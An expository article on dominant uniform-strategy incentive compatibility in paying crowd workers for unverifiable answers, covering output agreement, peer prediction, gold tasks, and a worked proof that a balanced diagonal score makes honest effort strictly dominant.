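# Dominant uniform-strategy incentive compatibility in payments for answers that cannot all be checked

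## Why paying for unverifiable answers is hard

A rule for paying people for answers has dominant uniform-strategy incentive compatibility (DUSIC) if a worker expects strictly more from doing the work and reporting the result honestly than from behaving in any other way, no matter what the other workers do, provided that each worker treats every task in a batch alike. The idea comes from research in game theory and computer science on buying information that the buyer cannot fully check. Companies buy such information when they hire crowds over the internet to label images or screen posts for abuse, and large online courses rely on it when students grade one another's essays. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that a requester who monitored every worker on every task would have as much work as if she did the tasks herself.

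### A batch of photographs

Suppose the operator of a photo-sharing site has a long queue of photographs that users have flagged. The operator hires workers online to mark each photograph "yes" if it breaks the site's rules and "no" if it doesn't. Each worker gets a batch of 20. Four in ten of the flagged photographs break the rules, but the operator doesn't know which ones.

The correct answer for a photograph is its *ground truth*. A worker who examines the photograph privately forms an *observed answer* (game theorists call it a signal) and then submits a *report*, which may differ from the observed answer. Examining a photograph takes *effort*, which costs the worker the equivalent of one cent. With effort, a worker's observed answer is right nine times in ten, whether the ground truth is yes or no, and two workers who examine the same photograph make mistakes independently. Without effort,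 a worker learns nothing about the photograph but can still submit a report, and the operator sees only the reports.

The operator can compare a worker's reports with two kinds of evidence. Some photographs may be *gold tasks*, for which the operator already has the correct answer, perhaps because its own staff judged them. For the rest, it has only the reports of the worker's *peers*, other workers who did some of the same photographs. Gold tasks are more reliable evidence, but *Deep Bayesian Trust* (Goel and Faltings, 2018) describes two drawbacks: the operator spends part of its budget on answers it already has, and gold tasks that many workers see tend to leak.

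### Flat pay and pay for agreement

The simplest rule pays a fixed amount per report, say 10 cents. A worker who examines a photograph nets 9 cents, and one who types "no" without looking nets 10. Over the batch, working earns a net $1.80 and skipping earns $2.00. A higher rate does not help, because a worker who skips still saves the cost of the effort. Some people will work conscientiously anyway, but the rule gives them no reason to. Something similar happened at the news site Slashdot, where users earned points for rating comments. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) reports that staff noticed ratings sometimes came in faster than anyone could have read the comments, and called this "vote dumping".

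Paying workers for agreement does not fix this, because they can earn more by agreeing without doing the work. Under a rule called output agreement, a worker earns 10 cents if their report on a photograph matches a peer's, and nothing otherwise. If both workers examine the photograph and report honestly, they match when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so 82% of the time. Each expects 8.2 cents, or 7.2 after the cost of effort. If both instead answer "no" to everything, they always match and each keeps the full 10 cents, so the operator pays more than before and learns nothing about the photographs.

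Output agreement has still had some success in practice. In the ESP game, an online game from 2004, two players earned points by typing the same word for an image. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) cites a count of over a hundred million images labeled through the game. *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, a 2023 survey by Faltings, uses the game to illustrate the weakness of output agreement: both players could type "horse" for every picture and be sure of their points. The game's designers kept a list of taboo words that earned nothing, but this fails when a taboo word is the right label.

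Agreement pay can also go wrong when the peer is honest. Suppose the operator sends out ordinary uploads instead of flagged ones, and only 5% of them break the rules. Out of 1,000 such photographs, a worker who examines them all will correctly see a violation in 45 of the 50 that break the rules and mistakenly see one in 95 of the 950 that don't. So when the worker sees a violation, the probability that the photograph really contains one is 45/140, or about 0.32, and the probability that an honest peer will report "yes" is only about 0.36. The worker is therefore more likely to match the peer by reporting "no". A worker who never looks and always answers "no" will match this peer 86% of the time, compared with 82% for one who looks and reports honestly, and saves the effort of looking.

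Miller and colleagues give a similar example with product ratings. A product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A buyer who has had a bad experience still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one. If she is paid for matching the next buyer's rating, she will report a good experience instead of her bad one.

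### Best responses, equilibria and dominance

Honesty holds up better on the flagged photographs, where violations are common, and a few ideas from game theory let us say how much better. A *strategy* is a worker's whole plan, which covers whether to make the effort and what to report after each possible verdict. Its *expected reward* is the average payment over everything the worker cannot foresee, such as the ground truth, mistakes and the peer's random choices. A strategy is a *best response* to the others' strategies if no other strategy has a higher expected reward against them.

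The table shows a worker's expected earnings per flagged photograph under agreement pay, in cents after the cost of effort, when the worker and the peer each use one of the same two strategies.

| Worker's strategy | Peer works and reports honestly | Peer always answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Work and report honestly | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Always answer "no" | 5.8 | 10.0 |

An honest worker reports "no" on 58% of flagged photographs (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9), so a worker who always answers "no" matches an honest peer 58% of the time, which gives the 5.8. Subtracting the one-cent cost of effort gives the 4.8.

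If the peer is honest, honest work earns more, 7.2 against 5.8. Two workers who both work honestly are therefore in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither gains by changing strategy alone. Because each worker holds a private verdict, this is more precisely a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium*, which requires more than the table shows. Reporting honestly has to be the best choice after each verdict, given what that verdict implies about the peer's. That condition holds here, because a worker who sees a violation expects an honest peer to report "yes" with probability 0.79, and a worker who sees none expects "no" with probability 0.84. Other plans, such as working and then reporting the opposite, earn less still.

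The bottom right-hand cell, where neither worker looks, is also an equilibrium, and it pays better. On the figures in the table, working is worthwhile only if a worker is at least about 79% sure that the peer works too. Higher pay lowers that threshold, but only to about 64%. At very high rates the one-cent cost of working stops mattering, but raising the rate also raises the reward for agreeing without looking.

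The good equilibrium may also be fragile, even among workers who trust each other. A worker's verdict usually depends on whether an impression falls above or below some threshold. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models the impression as a number, the sum of a quality that everyone perceives and noise specific to each worker, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. Workers are told to report "high" above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.1, a worker whose impression is 0.11 should report "high", but the chance that a peer's impression is also above 0.1 is only about 0.48, so "low" pays better. The workers just above the threshold switch to "low", which effectively raises the threshold and gives the next workers the same reason to switch. In this model, the drift ends with everyone reporting "low" whatever they see. The only finite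 threshold that is an equilibrium is exactly 0, and any small error moves workers away from it. It is unclear how quickly real workers would drift, since the gains from switching near the threshold are tiny. Experiments with other payments based on peers' reports have had mixed results. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) cites several in which people reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

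A worker with a *dominant* strategy doesn't have to trust the others to act in a particular way. Suppose a worker who uses strategy s expects a payoff of u(s, t) when the others use strategies t. *Dominant Strategies*, teaching material by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, says that s strictly dominates s′ if u(s, t) > u(s′, t) for every t, and very weakly dominates it if u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t) for every t. Ordinary weak dominance also requires the second inequality to be strict for at least one t. A strategy that strictly dominates all the others is the best response to whatever the other workers do, and if every worker has one, the game has a single equilibrium. In the table, neither row dominates the other, because the upper row is better in the left column and the lower row is better in the right.

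The weak versions are of little use to the operator. If workers did not mind effort, flat pay would make honest work very weakly dominant, since no strategy would earn more than any other, but typing "no" throughout would be very weakly dominant too. Waggoner and Chen make this point about constant payments and add that, on a multiple-choice questionnaire, choosing the first option every time may be easier than finding the true answer. Workers who do mind effort have a reason to skip the work when it pays no more than guessing.

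Gold tasks can achieve the strict version. Suppose the operator hides a few gold photographs in each batch and pays, for every photograph in the batch, 10 cents times the worker's accuracy on the gold ones. A worker who cannot tell which photographs are gold expects 9 − 1 = 8 cents per photograph from honest work and 6 from always answering "no". The peer does not affect the payment, so the two columns of the table become identical and the upper row is higher in both. But on ordinary uploads, where 95% of the right answers are "no", the same rule would yield 9.5 cents for always answering "no" and 8 for honest work, so even with known answers the operator needs a well-chosen score.

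Peers' reports alone cannot ensure that a worker looks at the photographs. If a peer's reports are unrelated to the photographs, the expected reward for each possible report does not depend on what the photographs show, so the worker can pick the best report without looking. Waggoner and Chen prove that uninformative equilibria are almost unavoidable when the buyer has nothing to verify against. As Gao and colleagues write, agents "can only be rewarded for coordination, not for accuracy."

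### From peer prediction to DUSIC

The literature began with the more modest aim of making honesty an equilibrium. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a payment scheme for product reviews in a 2002 working paper, and the version that *Management Science* published in 2005 gave the field its name, peer prediction. In that version, the operator no longer pays workers for matching a peer's report. Instead, the operator uses a worker's report to calculate how likely each possible peer report is, and pays the worker according to how well this forecast fits what the peer actually reports. The payment formula is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true beliefs. In the product-rating example, with a logarithmic scoring rule, the buyer who had a bad experience expects a score of −0.69 if she admits it and −0.75 if she hides it. She therefore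 no longer gains by switching to the more likely answer, provided that the peer is honest.

Larger payments can motivate effort. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the incentive to be honest, and Miller and colleagues show that a large enough multiple makes examining the product worth the effort, again if the others examine it too. The same is true of agreement pay on the flagged photographs when the peer is honest. Honest work costs one cent and raises the chance of a match by 24 percentage points, so it is the better choice once the rate exceeds about 4.2 cents (1 / 0.24). Later papers rely heavily on scaling. They prove their results about rewards alone, then scale the payments until the advantage of honest work covers the effort.

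However, the method requires the operator to know how common each ground truth is and how accurate the workers are, and the workers have to share those beliefs. Faltings says this is why nobody has ever used it in practice. It also doesn't eliminate blind agreement. Dasgupta and Ghosh report that in some schemes of this family, always answering "good" and always answering "bad" are both equilibria, and at least one of them pays more than answering truthfully.

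Dasgupta and Ghosh's own contribution was to focus on the worker's choice of effort and to use the fact that workers do many tasks. When two workers agree on a single photograph, their agreement doesn't show whether they were careful or idle. Over a batch, the difference can be detected, because idle workers agree just as often when their reports are on different photographs as when they are on the same one. Dasgupta and Ghosh subtract the rate of agreement across different photographs from the reward, so answering "no" to everything earns nothing. For yes/no tasks, they prove that full effort with honest reports is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays the workers more. However, a worker's best choice still depends on what the others do, and honest work also earns nothing if the other workers are idle.

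Goel and Faltings named the stronger requirement dominant uniform strategy incentive compatibility in an April 2018 preprint, and presented the paper at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2019. "Uniform" means that a worker follows the same strategy, which may be random, on every task in a batch. To get dominance, they went back to gold tasks but gave them to only a small, fixed number of workers. They scored the other workers using answers from workers whose accuracy they had already estimated.

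## Listing what a worker can do and stating the property

Proving that honest work beats every alternative requires a complete list of the alternatives. Goel and Faltings build their list from a choice about effort and three tables of probabilities. Each task has K possible answers, numbered from 0 to K − 1. For the flagged photographs, K is 2, with 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes".

### Effort, reporting and skill

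The worker first decides whether to make an effort. Goel and Faltings write e = 1 for a worwho does, at some positive cost, and e = 0 for one who doesn't. Dasgupta and Ghosh had used the same all-or-nothing choice. In their version, a worker who makes no effort still forms an impression of the task, but it is right only half the time, so reporting it faithfully is no better than guessing.

The *reporting matrix* S describes how a worker who has made the effort turns the observed answer into a report. Its entry S[x, y] is the probability that the worker reports y after observing x, so each row sums to one. Honest reporting is the identity matrix. A worker who skipped the task has observed nothing, so the matrix has only one row of K probabilities. If the possible answers are 0 and 1, for instance, always answering 0 is the row (1, 0).

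For yes/no tasks, the matrix is determined by two numbers, the probability of reporting 0 after seeing 0 and the probability of reporting 1 after seeing 1. Every reporting rule is therefore a point in a square. Honesty is the corner where both probabilities are 1, and systematic lying is the opposite corner, where both are 0. The other two corners are "always 0" and "always 1". Dasgupta and Ghosh show that any rule in the square is a weighted average of these four, which can greatly reduce later checking.

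The operator wants to know about the photographs, so the model also has to say how good the worker is at judging them. In the *proficiency matrix* A, the entry A[g, x] is the probability that a worker who makes the effort observes x when the ground truth is g. Goel and Faltings take this from a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene. Each worker can have a different A, and it is a matter of ability, not choice. The workers so far have been right nine times in ten on both kinds of photograph. Now take a less skilled one, with

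A = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.3, 0.7]].

The first row covers harmless photographs, in which this worker correctly sees no violation 80% of the time and wrongly sees one 20% of the time. The second row covers photographs with a real violation, which she misses 30% of the time and catches 70% of the time.

The *trustworthiness matrix* T connects the truth directly to the report: T[g, y] is the probability that the worker reports y when the ground truth is g. If the worker makes the effort, then

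T[g, y] = Σₓ A[g, x] S[x, y],

or T = AS for short. The sum runs over everything the worker might have observed, and the formula works because the worker learns about the ground truth only through the observed answer. If the worker makes no effort, the report has no connection to the truth, and every row of T is the same row of reporting probabilities.

Suppose the less skilled worker reports every violation she sees but also reports 1 half the time when she sees a 0, perhaps to look vigilant. When a photograph is harmless, she sees a 0 with probability 0.8, so she reports 0 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6. When a photograph breaks the rules, she sees a 0 with probability 0.3, so she reports 0 with probability 0.15 and 1 with probability 0.85. The table compares this behaviour with four others.

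| Behaviour | S | T | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and report honestly | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[0.8, 0.2], [0.3, 0.7]] | Truthful |
| Always answer 0 without looking | (1, 0) | [[1, 0], [1, 0]] | Heuristic |
| Work, then answer 0 with probability 0.6 regardless | [[0.6, 0.4], [0.6, 0.4]] | [[0.6, 0.4], [0.6, 0.4]] | Heuristic |
| Work and report the opposite | [[0, 1], [1, 0]] | [[0.2, 0.8], [0.7, 0.3]] | Relabelling |
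| Work and report a seen 0 as 1 half the time | [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 1]] | [[0.4, 0.6], [0.15, 0.85]] | Partial misreporting |

A strategy is *truthful* if the worker does the task and S is the identity. It is *heuristic* if she skips the task, or does it but uses an S with identical rows, so that her report is unrelated to what she saw. Heuristic strategies include the most obvious form of collusion, in which a group agrees on a default answer. *Relabelling*, which Goel and Faltings call a permutation strategy, means doing the task and then swapping the answers around in a fixed way. There is one way to do this with two answers and five with three. Every other strategy is partial misreporting. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, give the example of students who grade essays from one to five and report a one whenever an essay seems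 to deserve a one or a two.

The operator sees only reports, so the most it can learn about a worker is T. It cannot distinguish a worker who does the task and ignores the result from one who never looks and draws an answer with the same odds. Both have the same T and earn the same reward, so the worker who looked has wasted the effort. The operator also cannot tell dishonesty from lack of skill. An honest worker with proficiency matrix [[0.4, 0.6], [0.15, 0.85]] would have the same T as the half-time misreporter in the last row.

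### The definition

A worker with a batch of 20 photographs could treat each one differently. Goel and Faltings consider only *uniform* strategies, in which e and S are the same for every task. Rolling a die for every photograph and answering "yes" on a six counts as uniform, even though the reports vary. They justify the restriction by arguing that a requester can group similar tasks so that workers don't strategically distinguish between them. The assumption is common in this literature. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, calls such strategies consistent. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) calls them memoryless and transposes the matrices, so that the columns sum to one.

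Let u(e, S; σ) be a worker's expected reward, after subtracting the cost of effort, when she uses effort e and reporting rule S and the others use strategies σ. A payment rule is DUSIC if

u(1, I; σ) > u(e, S; σ)

for every uniform strategy (e, S) other than the truthful one, (1, I), and for every combination σ of uniform strategies. Goel and Faltings word the definition in terms of reward alone but scale the payments to cover the effort, so the inequality has to hold for net earnings.

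The following rule satisfies the definition for the less skilled worker. The operator hides one gold photograph in each batch. The worker scores 10 points for a correct "no" on it, 15 for a correct "yes" and nothing for a mistake. The pay for every photograph in the batch is one cent per point. Four in ten photographs break the rules, so honest work earns an average of 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 15 = 9 cents per photograph, or 8 after the cost of effort. Always answering "no" and always answering "yes" each earn 6 on average. Reporting the opposite earns 3, before the cost of effort.

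The rest of the square doesn't need checking because expected pay under this rule is linear in S. A mixture of reporting rules therefore earns the average of what its parts earn and cannot beat the best of them. For example, the half-time misreporter mixes honesty and "always yes" equally and earns 7.5 cents, halfway between 9 and 6. Shnayder and colleagues use the same reasoning to restrict their analysis to strategies without randomness.

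### Rules that fail one clause each

The guarantee concerns the expected reward, which is an average. Suppose the operator keeps the points but replaces the payment with a fixed bonus for workers who score 15. The truthful strategy still has the highest expected score, but always answering "yes" wins the bonus more often. An honest worker reaches 15 only if the gold photograph is a violation and she catches it, which happens 28% of the time (0.4 × 0.7). A worker who always answers "yes" reaches 15 whenever the gold photograph is a violation, which happens 40% of the time. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, find the same reversal in the Peer Truth Serum, a rule that pays workers for agreeing with a peer and pays more when the shared answer is rare. They point out that requesters often prefer threshold bonuses, and that students who grade one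 another may care about their letter grade rather than the underlying score.

One remedy is to turn the points into lottery tickets. If a score of 15 wins a prize for certain and a score of 10 wins it with probability two thirds, honest work wins 60% of the time and either constant answer wins 40%. Anyone who wants the prize then has a reason to report honestly. But the lottery adds luck to the reward, and Zhang and colleagues show that scores then respond much less to effort, relative to their random variation.

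A rule fails on "strictly" if honesty is always among the best strategies but sometimes ties with another, as it does under Kong's rule. This rule divides the tasks that two workers share into two groups and counts how often each pair of answers occurred in each group. With yes/no answers, the counts for each group form a two-by-two table. The rule takes the determinant of each table (the product of the diagonal cells minus the product of the other two) and pays the worker the product of the two determinants. Kong proves that no uniform strategy has a higher expected payment than honest reporting, whatever uniform strategies the others use. In Kong's illustration, the determinants are −6 and −4, so the payment is 24. If the worker had reversed every answer, the rows of both tables would have swapped places, giving determinants of 6 and 4 and the same payment.

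This tie may not matter much in practice. Shnayder and colleagues think relabelling is unlikely to be a problem, since workers would have to coordinate on it and would gain nothing. A more worrying tie occurs when the peer gives the same answer to everything. Both determinants are then zero, so every strategy earns nothing, and a worker who minds the effort will skip it. Kong leaves the cost of effort out of the main analysis, with restaurant reviews as the example, and says that the goal would have to change where effort matters, because it is impossible to motivate effort when nobody else makes any.

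The "uniform" clause includes random strategies, and a payment rule can fail because of those alone. Suppose the operator knows that 40% of the photographs break the rules and pays 10 cents per photograph, minus one cent for every 10 percentage points by which the worker's share of "yes" answers in the batch differs from 40%. The less skilled worker happens to see a violation in exactly 40% of photographs (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7). If she reports honestly on 20 photographs, chance variation in her share costs her about 0.9 cents per photograph on average, so she earns about 9.1 cents, or 8.1 after effort. Reporting the opposite leaves about 7.0 after effort, always answering "no" earns 6, and always answering "yes" earns 4. Honest work beats every strategy without randomness, no matter what anyone else does. But a worker who answers "yes" at random 40% of the time, without looking at the photographs,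 also earns about 9.1 and has no effort to subtract.

Pay here depends on the distance from a target and is no longer linear in S, so checking the corners of the square is not enough. A random mixture of "always no" and "always yes" earns far more than either one alone. Dasgupta and Ghosh mention rewards for matching the base rate and note that a requester would have to combine them with a reward for agreement, since workers could otherwise earn them by tossing a coin with the right bias.

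Limiting workers to uniform strategies also makes the requirement easier to meet, because it rules out strategies that vary from task to task. Shnayder and colleagues prove that this limit makes no difference for some rules: if each worker sees the tasks in random order and the expected score is linear in how often each pair of reports occurs, a worker who varies her strategy earns the same as one who uses the average of those strategies throughout. This result does not cover Kong's rule, which multiplies determinants and so is not linear in this way. More generally, *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) argues that without known answers, no rule can make honesty strictly dominant once workers may use a different strategy on each task.

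Most rules based on peers' reports fail the last clause, "no matter what uniform strategies other workers use". Dasgupta and Ghosh's own rule, which subtracts agreement across different photographs, fails it too. Two honest workers with the proficiency matrix above agree on 64% of shared photographs and would agree on 52% of unrelated ones, a difference of 12 percentage points. Against an honest peer, a heuristic strategy yields a difference of 0 and relabelling yields −12, so with large enough payments honest work is strictly better than any alternative, including mixed strategies. But if the peer reverses every answer, honest work yields −12 and reversing yields 12. If the peer is idle, skipping the work is best.

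The clause covers any plan the other workers might follow, but not the case where a worker already knows what the others reported. Liu and Chen point out that a worker who has seen the answer that will determine her score does best to copy it, even when that answer is the ground truth. DUSIC therefore depends on keeping gold answers and peers' reports secret until the worker has finished.

### Why the property matters

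Under the agreement pay for flagged photographs, a worker had to be about 79% sure that the peer was working for it to make sense to work. A DUSIC rule has no such threshold. A worker who trusts the others completely and one who thinks they are all guessing have the same best strategy, and they don't need the shared beliefs about base rates and accuracy that Miller and colleagues' scheme relied on. Liu and Chen aim for a similar property, which is strict only when the peers' reports carry some information. They say that their workers need to know only that their own observations are informative. Workers don't need to know their own error rates, and the others don't need to know what a worker knows about himself or herself. The requester has to find out the error rates and base rates instead.

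Workers also don't have to coordinate to reach a good outcome, and collusion is hard to sustain. If a group agrees to answer "no" to everything, each member can earn more by quietly doing the work. When pay depends only on trusted checks, other workers' behaviour doesn't affect a worker's pay at all, and Gao and colleagues call this a single-agent game. DUSIC is a weaker requirement, because it lets pay for honest work depend on the peer's behaviour as long as honest work always earns the most.

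For a large crowd, this means that one group's carelessness or lack of ability doesn't give everyone else a reason to become careless. Goel and Faltings' guarantee assumes that a worker's observations are positively connected with the truth, which other papers assume for all workers at once. Under Goel and Faltings' rule, a worker who doesn't meet this assumption may have a different best strategy, but nobody else's changes. Even if every worker irrationally guessed, the rule would fall back on giving everyone gold tasks, and honest work would still be the best choice for any worker who thought it through.

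### Limits of the promise

A DUSIC rule can get workers to report what they see, but it can't make them more skilled. The less skilled worker is right about 76% of flagged photographs when she honestly does her best, and the operator has to get any further accuracy by combining several workers' reports or hiring other people. Someone who is right only 55% of the time on each kind of photograph may not try. Under the gold rule with 10 and 15 points, honest work would earn this worker 6.6 cents, or 5.6 after subtracting effort, while a constant answer earns 6. The operator would have to raise the pay by about two thirds to make honest work worthwhile. So whether a payment rule is DUSIC depends on who is doing the work.

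Higher pay would not make honest reporting the best strategy for a worker who does worse than chance. For example, a worker who has misunderstood the instructions might have A = [[0.4, 0.6], [0.7, 0.3]]. Under the gold rule, this worker would earn 4.2 cents by reporting honestly and 7.8 cents by reversing the reports. Goel and Faltings regard this kind of deviation as harmless because the reversed reports are more accurate and so better for the requester.

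The guarantee also does not cover behaviour missing from the list. In the model, a worker who makes an effort gets either a proper observation or nothing, but Gao and colleagues point out that a student can notice an essay's length or grammatical mistakes with almost no effort. If all the students grade by length, their reports will agree but may have little to do with quality. The list also omits strategies that vary across tasks. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, considers a peer who ignores four yes/no tasks and reports high, low, high, low. Under Kong's rule, a worker who reports honestly against this peer expects a payment of 0, while one who copies the pattern always gets 1. In the same example, two honest workers with perfectly matching observations would each expect only 1/4.

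## Scoring against known answers and proving strict dominance

The gold rule in the previous section paid 10 points for a correct "no" and 15 for a correct "yes". It would be simpler to pay each worker in proportion to the share of gold photographs she gets right, but as the example of ordinary uploads showed, a worker can then earn the most by not looking when one answer is much more common than the other.

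Suppose that 90% of the photographs are harmless, so the true answer is usually 0, and take the less skilled worker again, with

A = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.3, 0.7]].

The worker is right on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 79% of photographs if she works and reports honestly, but on 90% if she answers 0 to everything. Raising the rate per correct answer widens the gap in expected pay.

The same problem arises when choosing between judges instead of paying them. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, look at judges, human or automated, who label the outputs of language models. In one of their cases, 8.3% of the outputs are violations. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless outputs, while judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. Judge B has the higher accuracy, 0.90 against 0.85, despite missing nearly half of the violations. A judge who never reported a violation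 would be more accurate than either, at about 0.92.

### The diagonal score

Goel and Faltings' score gives each possible true answer the same weight, however common it is. It adds up the diagonal of the trustworthiness matrix and subtracts one:

R = T[0,0] + T[1,1] + … + T[K−1,K−1] − 1.

The worker's pay for the batch is β·R, where β is a positive amount of money that the operator chooses. To estimate R for the photographs, the operator adds the worker's accuracy on the harmless gold photographs to her accuracy on the gold violations and subtracts one. The operator therefore needs at least one gold task for every possible answer. One of each is enough to give the correct expected value, but a score based on two photographs can only be −1, 0 or 1 and depends heavily on luck.

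The less skilled worker has R = 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5 if she is honest. Always answering 0 gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, whether harmless photographs make up 60% of the queue or 99%. A perfect worker scores K − 1, which is 1 for yes/no tasks, and the lowest possible score is −1.

When there are two possible answers, R is Youden's J, a statistic that medical researchers have long used to assess diagnostic tests. It is the share of positives that the test catches plus the share of negatives that it clears, minus one. Collot and colleagues show why R matters for estimating how common violations are. If a fraction x of the photographs break the rules, the less skilled worker will report a violation on a fraction 0.7x + 0.2(1 − x), or 0.2 + 0.5x. The slope, 0.5, is her R. If one queue has 10% violations and another has 30%, she will honestly report violations on 25% and 35% of the photographs, a difference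 half as large as the real one. If her R were 0, she would report the same rate for both queues.

Raw accuracy also works if the gold set contains equal numbers of each answer. Accuracy on that set equals (R + 1)/K, so paying for accuracy is the same as paying for R, apart from a fixed amount and a change of scale. On a half-and-half gold set, the less skilled worker gets 75% right by working honestly and 50% by giving a constant answer. The rest of the queue can be unbalanced to any degree. Balanced gold sets are difficult to build because examples of a rare violation are expensive to collect, and Collot and colleagues say that gold sets are typically unbalanced for this reason.

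### Paying more for rare answers

An operator whose gold photographs come in the same proportions as the queue can get the same expected score another way. Let P(g) be the share of tasks whose true answer is g. The operator picks a gold task at random and pays 1/P(y) if the worker's report y is correct, and nothing if it is wrong. The truth is g with probability P(g), and the worker then gets it right with probability T[g,g] and earns 1/P(g). Her expected payment is

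Σ P(g) · T[g,g] · 1/P(g) = Σ T[g,g],

where both sums run over the possible truths g. The base rates cancel, and subtracting 1 leaves R. This requires every P(g) to be above zero, which Goel and Faltings assume.

The 10 and 15 points come from this formula. Six in ten of the flagged photographs were harmless and four in ten were not, which gives 6/0.6 = 10 and 6/0.4 = 15. That rule paid 6 cents times the diagonal sum, which equals a flat 6 cents plus 6R.

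Liu and Chen call this the 1/Prior score and relate it to a worker's error rates. With two answers, the expected payment is 2 minus the sum of the false-alarm and missed-violation rates. For the less skilled worker, it is 2 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 1.5, and R is 0.5 as before.

For a single photograph, a worker paid for raw accuracy does best to report the answer that is most probable given what she saw, whereas under the 1/Prior score she does best to report the answer whose probability has risen by the largest factor. Suppose 10% of photographs break the rules and she sees a violation. The probability of a real violation rises from 10% to 28% (0.07 / 0.25), a factor of 2.8, while the probability that the photograph is harmless falls from 90% to 72%, a factor of 0.8. These factors are her expected payments for the two reports, so she should report the violation even though she is probably wrong. *Peer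 Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) draws the same distinction for workers who are paid for matching a peer. Paying the same amount for every match works if the answer a worker observes is the one her peer is most likely to report. Paying one over the prior probability works if the observed answer has had the largest relative increase in probability, which is often a weaker condition.

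To keep weakly informed workers honest, the prize f(y) for a correct answer y has to be proportional to 1/P(y). A worker who knows only the base rates expects P(y)·f(y) from reporting y. If this product is larger for one answer than for the others, a worker whose observation barely changes her beliefs will report that answer whatever she saw. The product therefore has to be the same for every answer. Faltings and colleagues prove a result of this kind for matching against a peer. Under their assumptions, a worker's report can affect only one part of the payment, a prize for matching the peer, which is inversely proportional to how common the answer is. They also note that the operator can subtract a constant so that a worker with no information of her own has an expected payment of zero.

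The operator needs to know the base rates only approximately. Suppose it believes that 10% of photographs are violations and sets the prizes to 1/0.9 and 1/0.1. The less skilled worker still does best by reporting honestly after each observation as long as the true share of violations is between about 3% and 23%. Below that range, the worker earns more by always answering 0, and above it, by always answering 1. The range is wider for a more accurate worker.

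The drawback of the 1/Prior score is its high variance. With 10% violations and the 1 subtracted, a correct "no" on the gold photograph scores about 0.11, a correct "yes" scores 9 and a mistake scores −1. Most honest workers will therefore score either about 0.11 or −1, and a few will score 9. Estimating accuracy separately for each type of photograph avoids these extremes, if the operator has enough gold violations.

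### The proof

The proof that β·R is DUSIC compares honest work first with doing nothing, and then with every other way of reporting after doing the work. The worker must be unable to tell which tasks are gold, so that she reports on them by the same rule as on the rest of the batch.

If a worker uses a heuristic strategy, with or without effort, the rows of her T are identical. The diagonal therefore contains her probability of reporting each answer, so it sums to one and R = 0. For example, if she answers 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, the diagonal sum is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Goel and Faltings prove this as a separate result because it means that lazy workers who guess despite their incentives still expect to earn nothing.

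Now suppose she makes the effort. Then T = AS, and the diagonal sum is

Σ_g T[g,g] = Σ_g Σ_x A[g,x] · S[x,g] = Σ_x ( Σ_g S[x,g] · A[g,x] ).

The last step reorders the sum to separate the worker's decisions. The bracket for a given x depends only on how she reports after observing x, so she can maximise each bracket on its own. Since the weights S[x,g] are non-negative and add up to one, the bracket is a weighted average of the numbers in column x of A, which is highest when all the weight is on the largest number. After observing x, she therefore does best to report the truth g for which A[g,x] is largest, which is the truth under which she would have been most likely to observe x.

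Honest reporting is the only best choice if that truth is always x itself:

A[x,x] > A[g,x] for every x and every g ≠ x.

This is Goel and Faltings' condition on ability, which compares numbers in the same column of A. The less skilled worker's columns are (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.7), and the largest number in each is on the diagonal. If an off-diagonal entry equals or exceeds the diagonal entry in its column, a worker can misreport that column's observation without losing anything, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Goel and Faltings write the proof for two answers and say that it extends to more. Grouping the sum by observation handles any number of answers.

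It remains to compare honest work with no effort. Let C be the cost of doing the whole batch. Honest work earns β(trace A − 1) − C after effort, where trace A is the sum of the diagonal of A, and no effort earns 0. The ability condition guarantees that trace A is greater than 1. To see this, pick any row g of A, which adds up to 1. The diagonal entry in each column is at least as large as the entry from row g, and in every column other than g it is strictly larger, so the diagonal adds up to more than the row does. Honest work is then strictly better than no effort if

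β > C / (trace A − 1).

A worker can also mix effort with idleness, for instance by flipping a coin for each photograph and looking only if it comes up heads. Both R and the expected cost are averages over the two parts of such a mixture, so it earns an average of what the parts earn and cannot beat the better one. That completes the list of uniform strategies. The other workers' strategies do not appear anywhere in the calculation, so the inequality holds whatever they do. (When peers' answers replace most of the gold ones, it takes more work to keep the others out of the calculation.)

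For example, effort on a batch of 200 photographs costs C = $2 at one cent each. The less skilled worker has trace A − 1 = 0.5, so β must be above $4. With β = $6, her expected earnings are as follows.

| Behaviour | R | Expected pay, β·R | After effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and report honestly | 0.5 | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| Make no effort | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Work, then ignore what she saw | 0 | $0 | −$2.00 |
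| Work and report the opposite | −0.5 | −$3.00 | −$5.00 |
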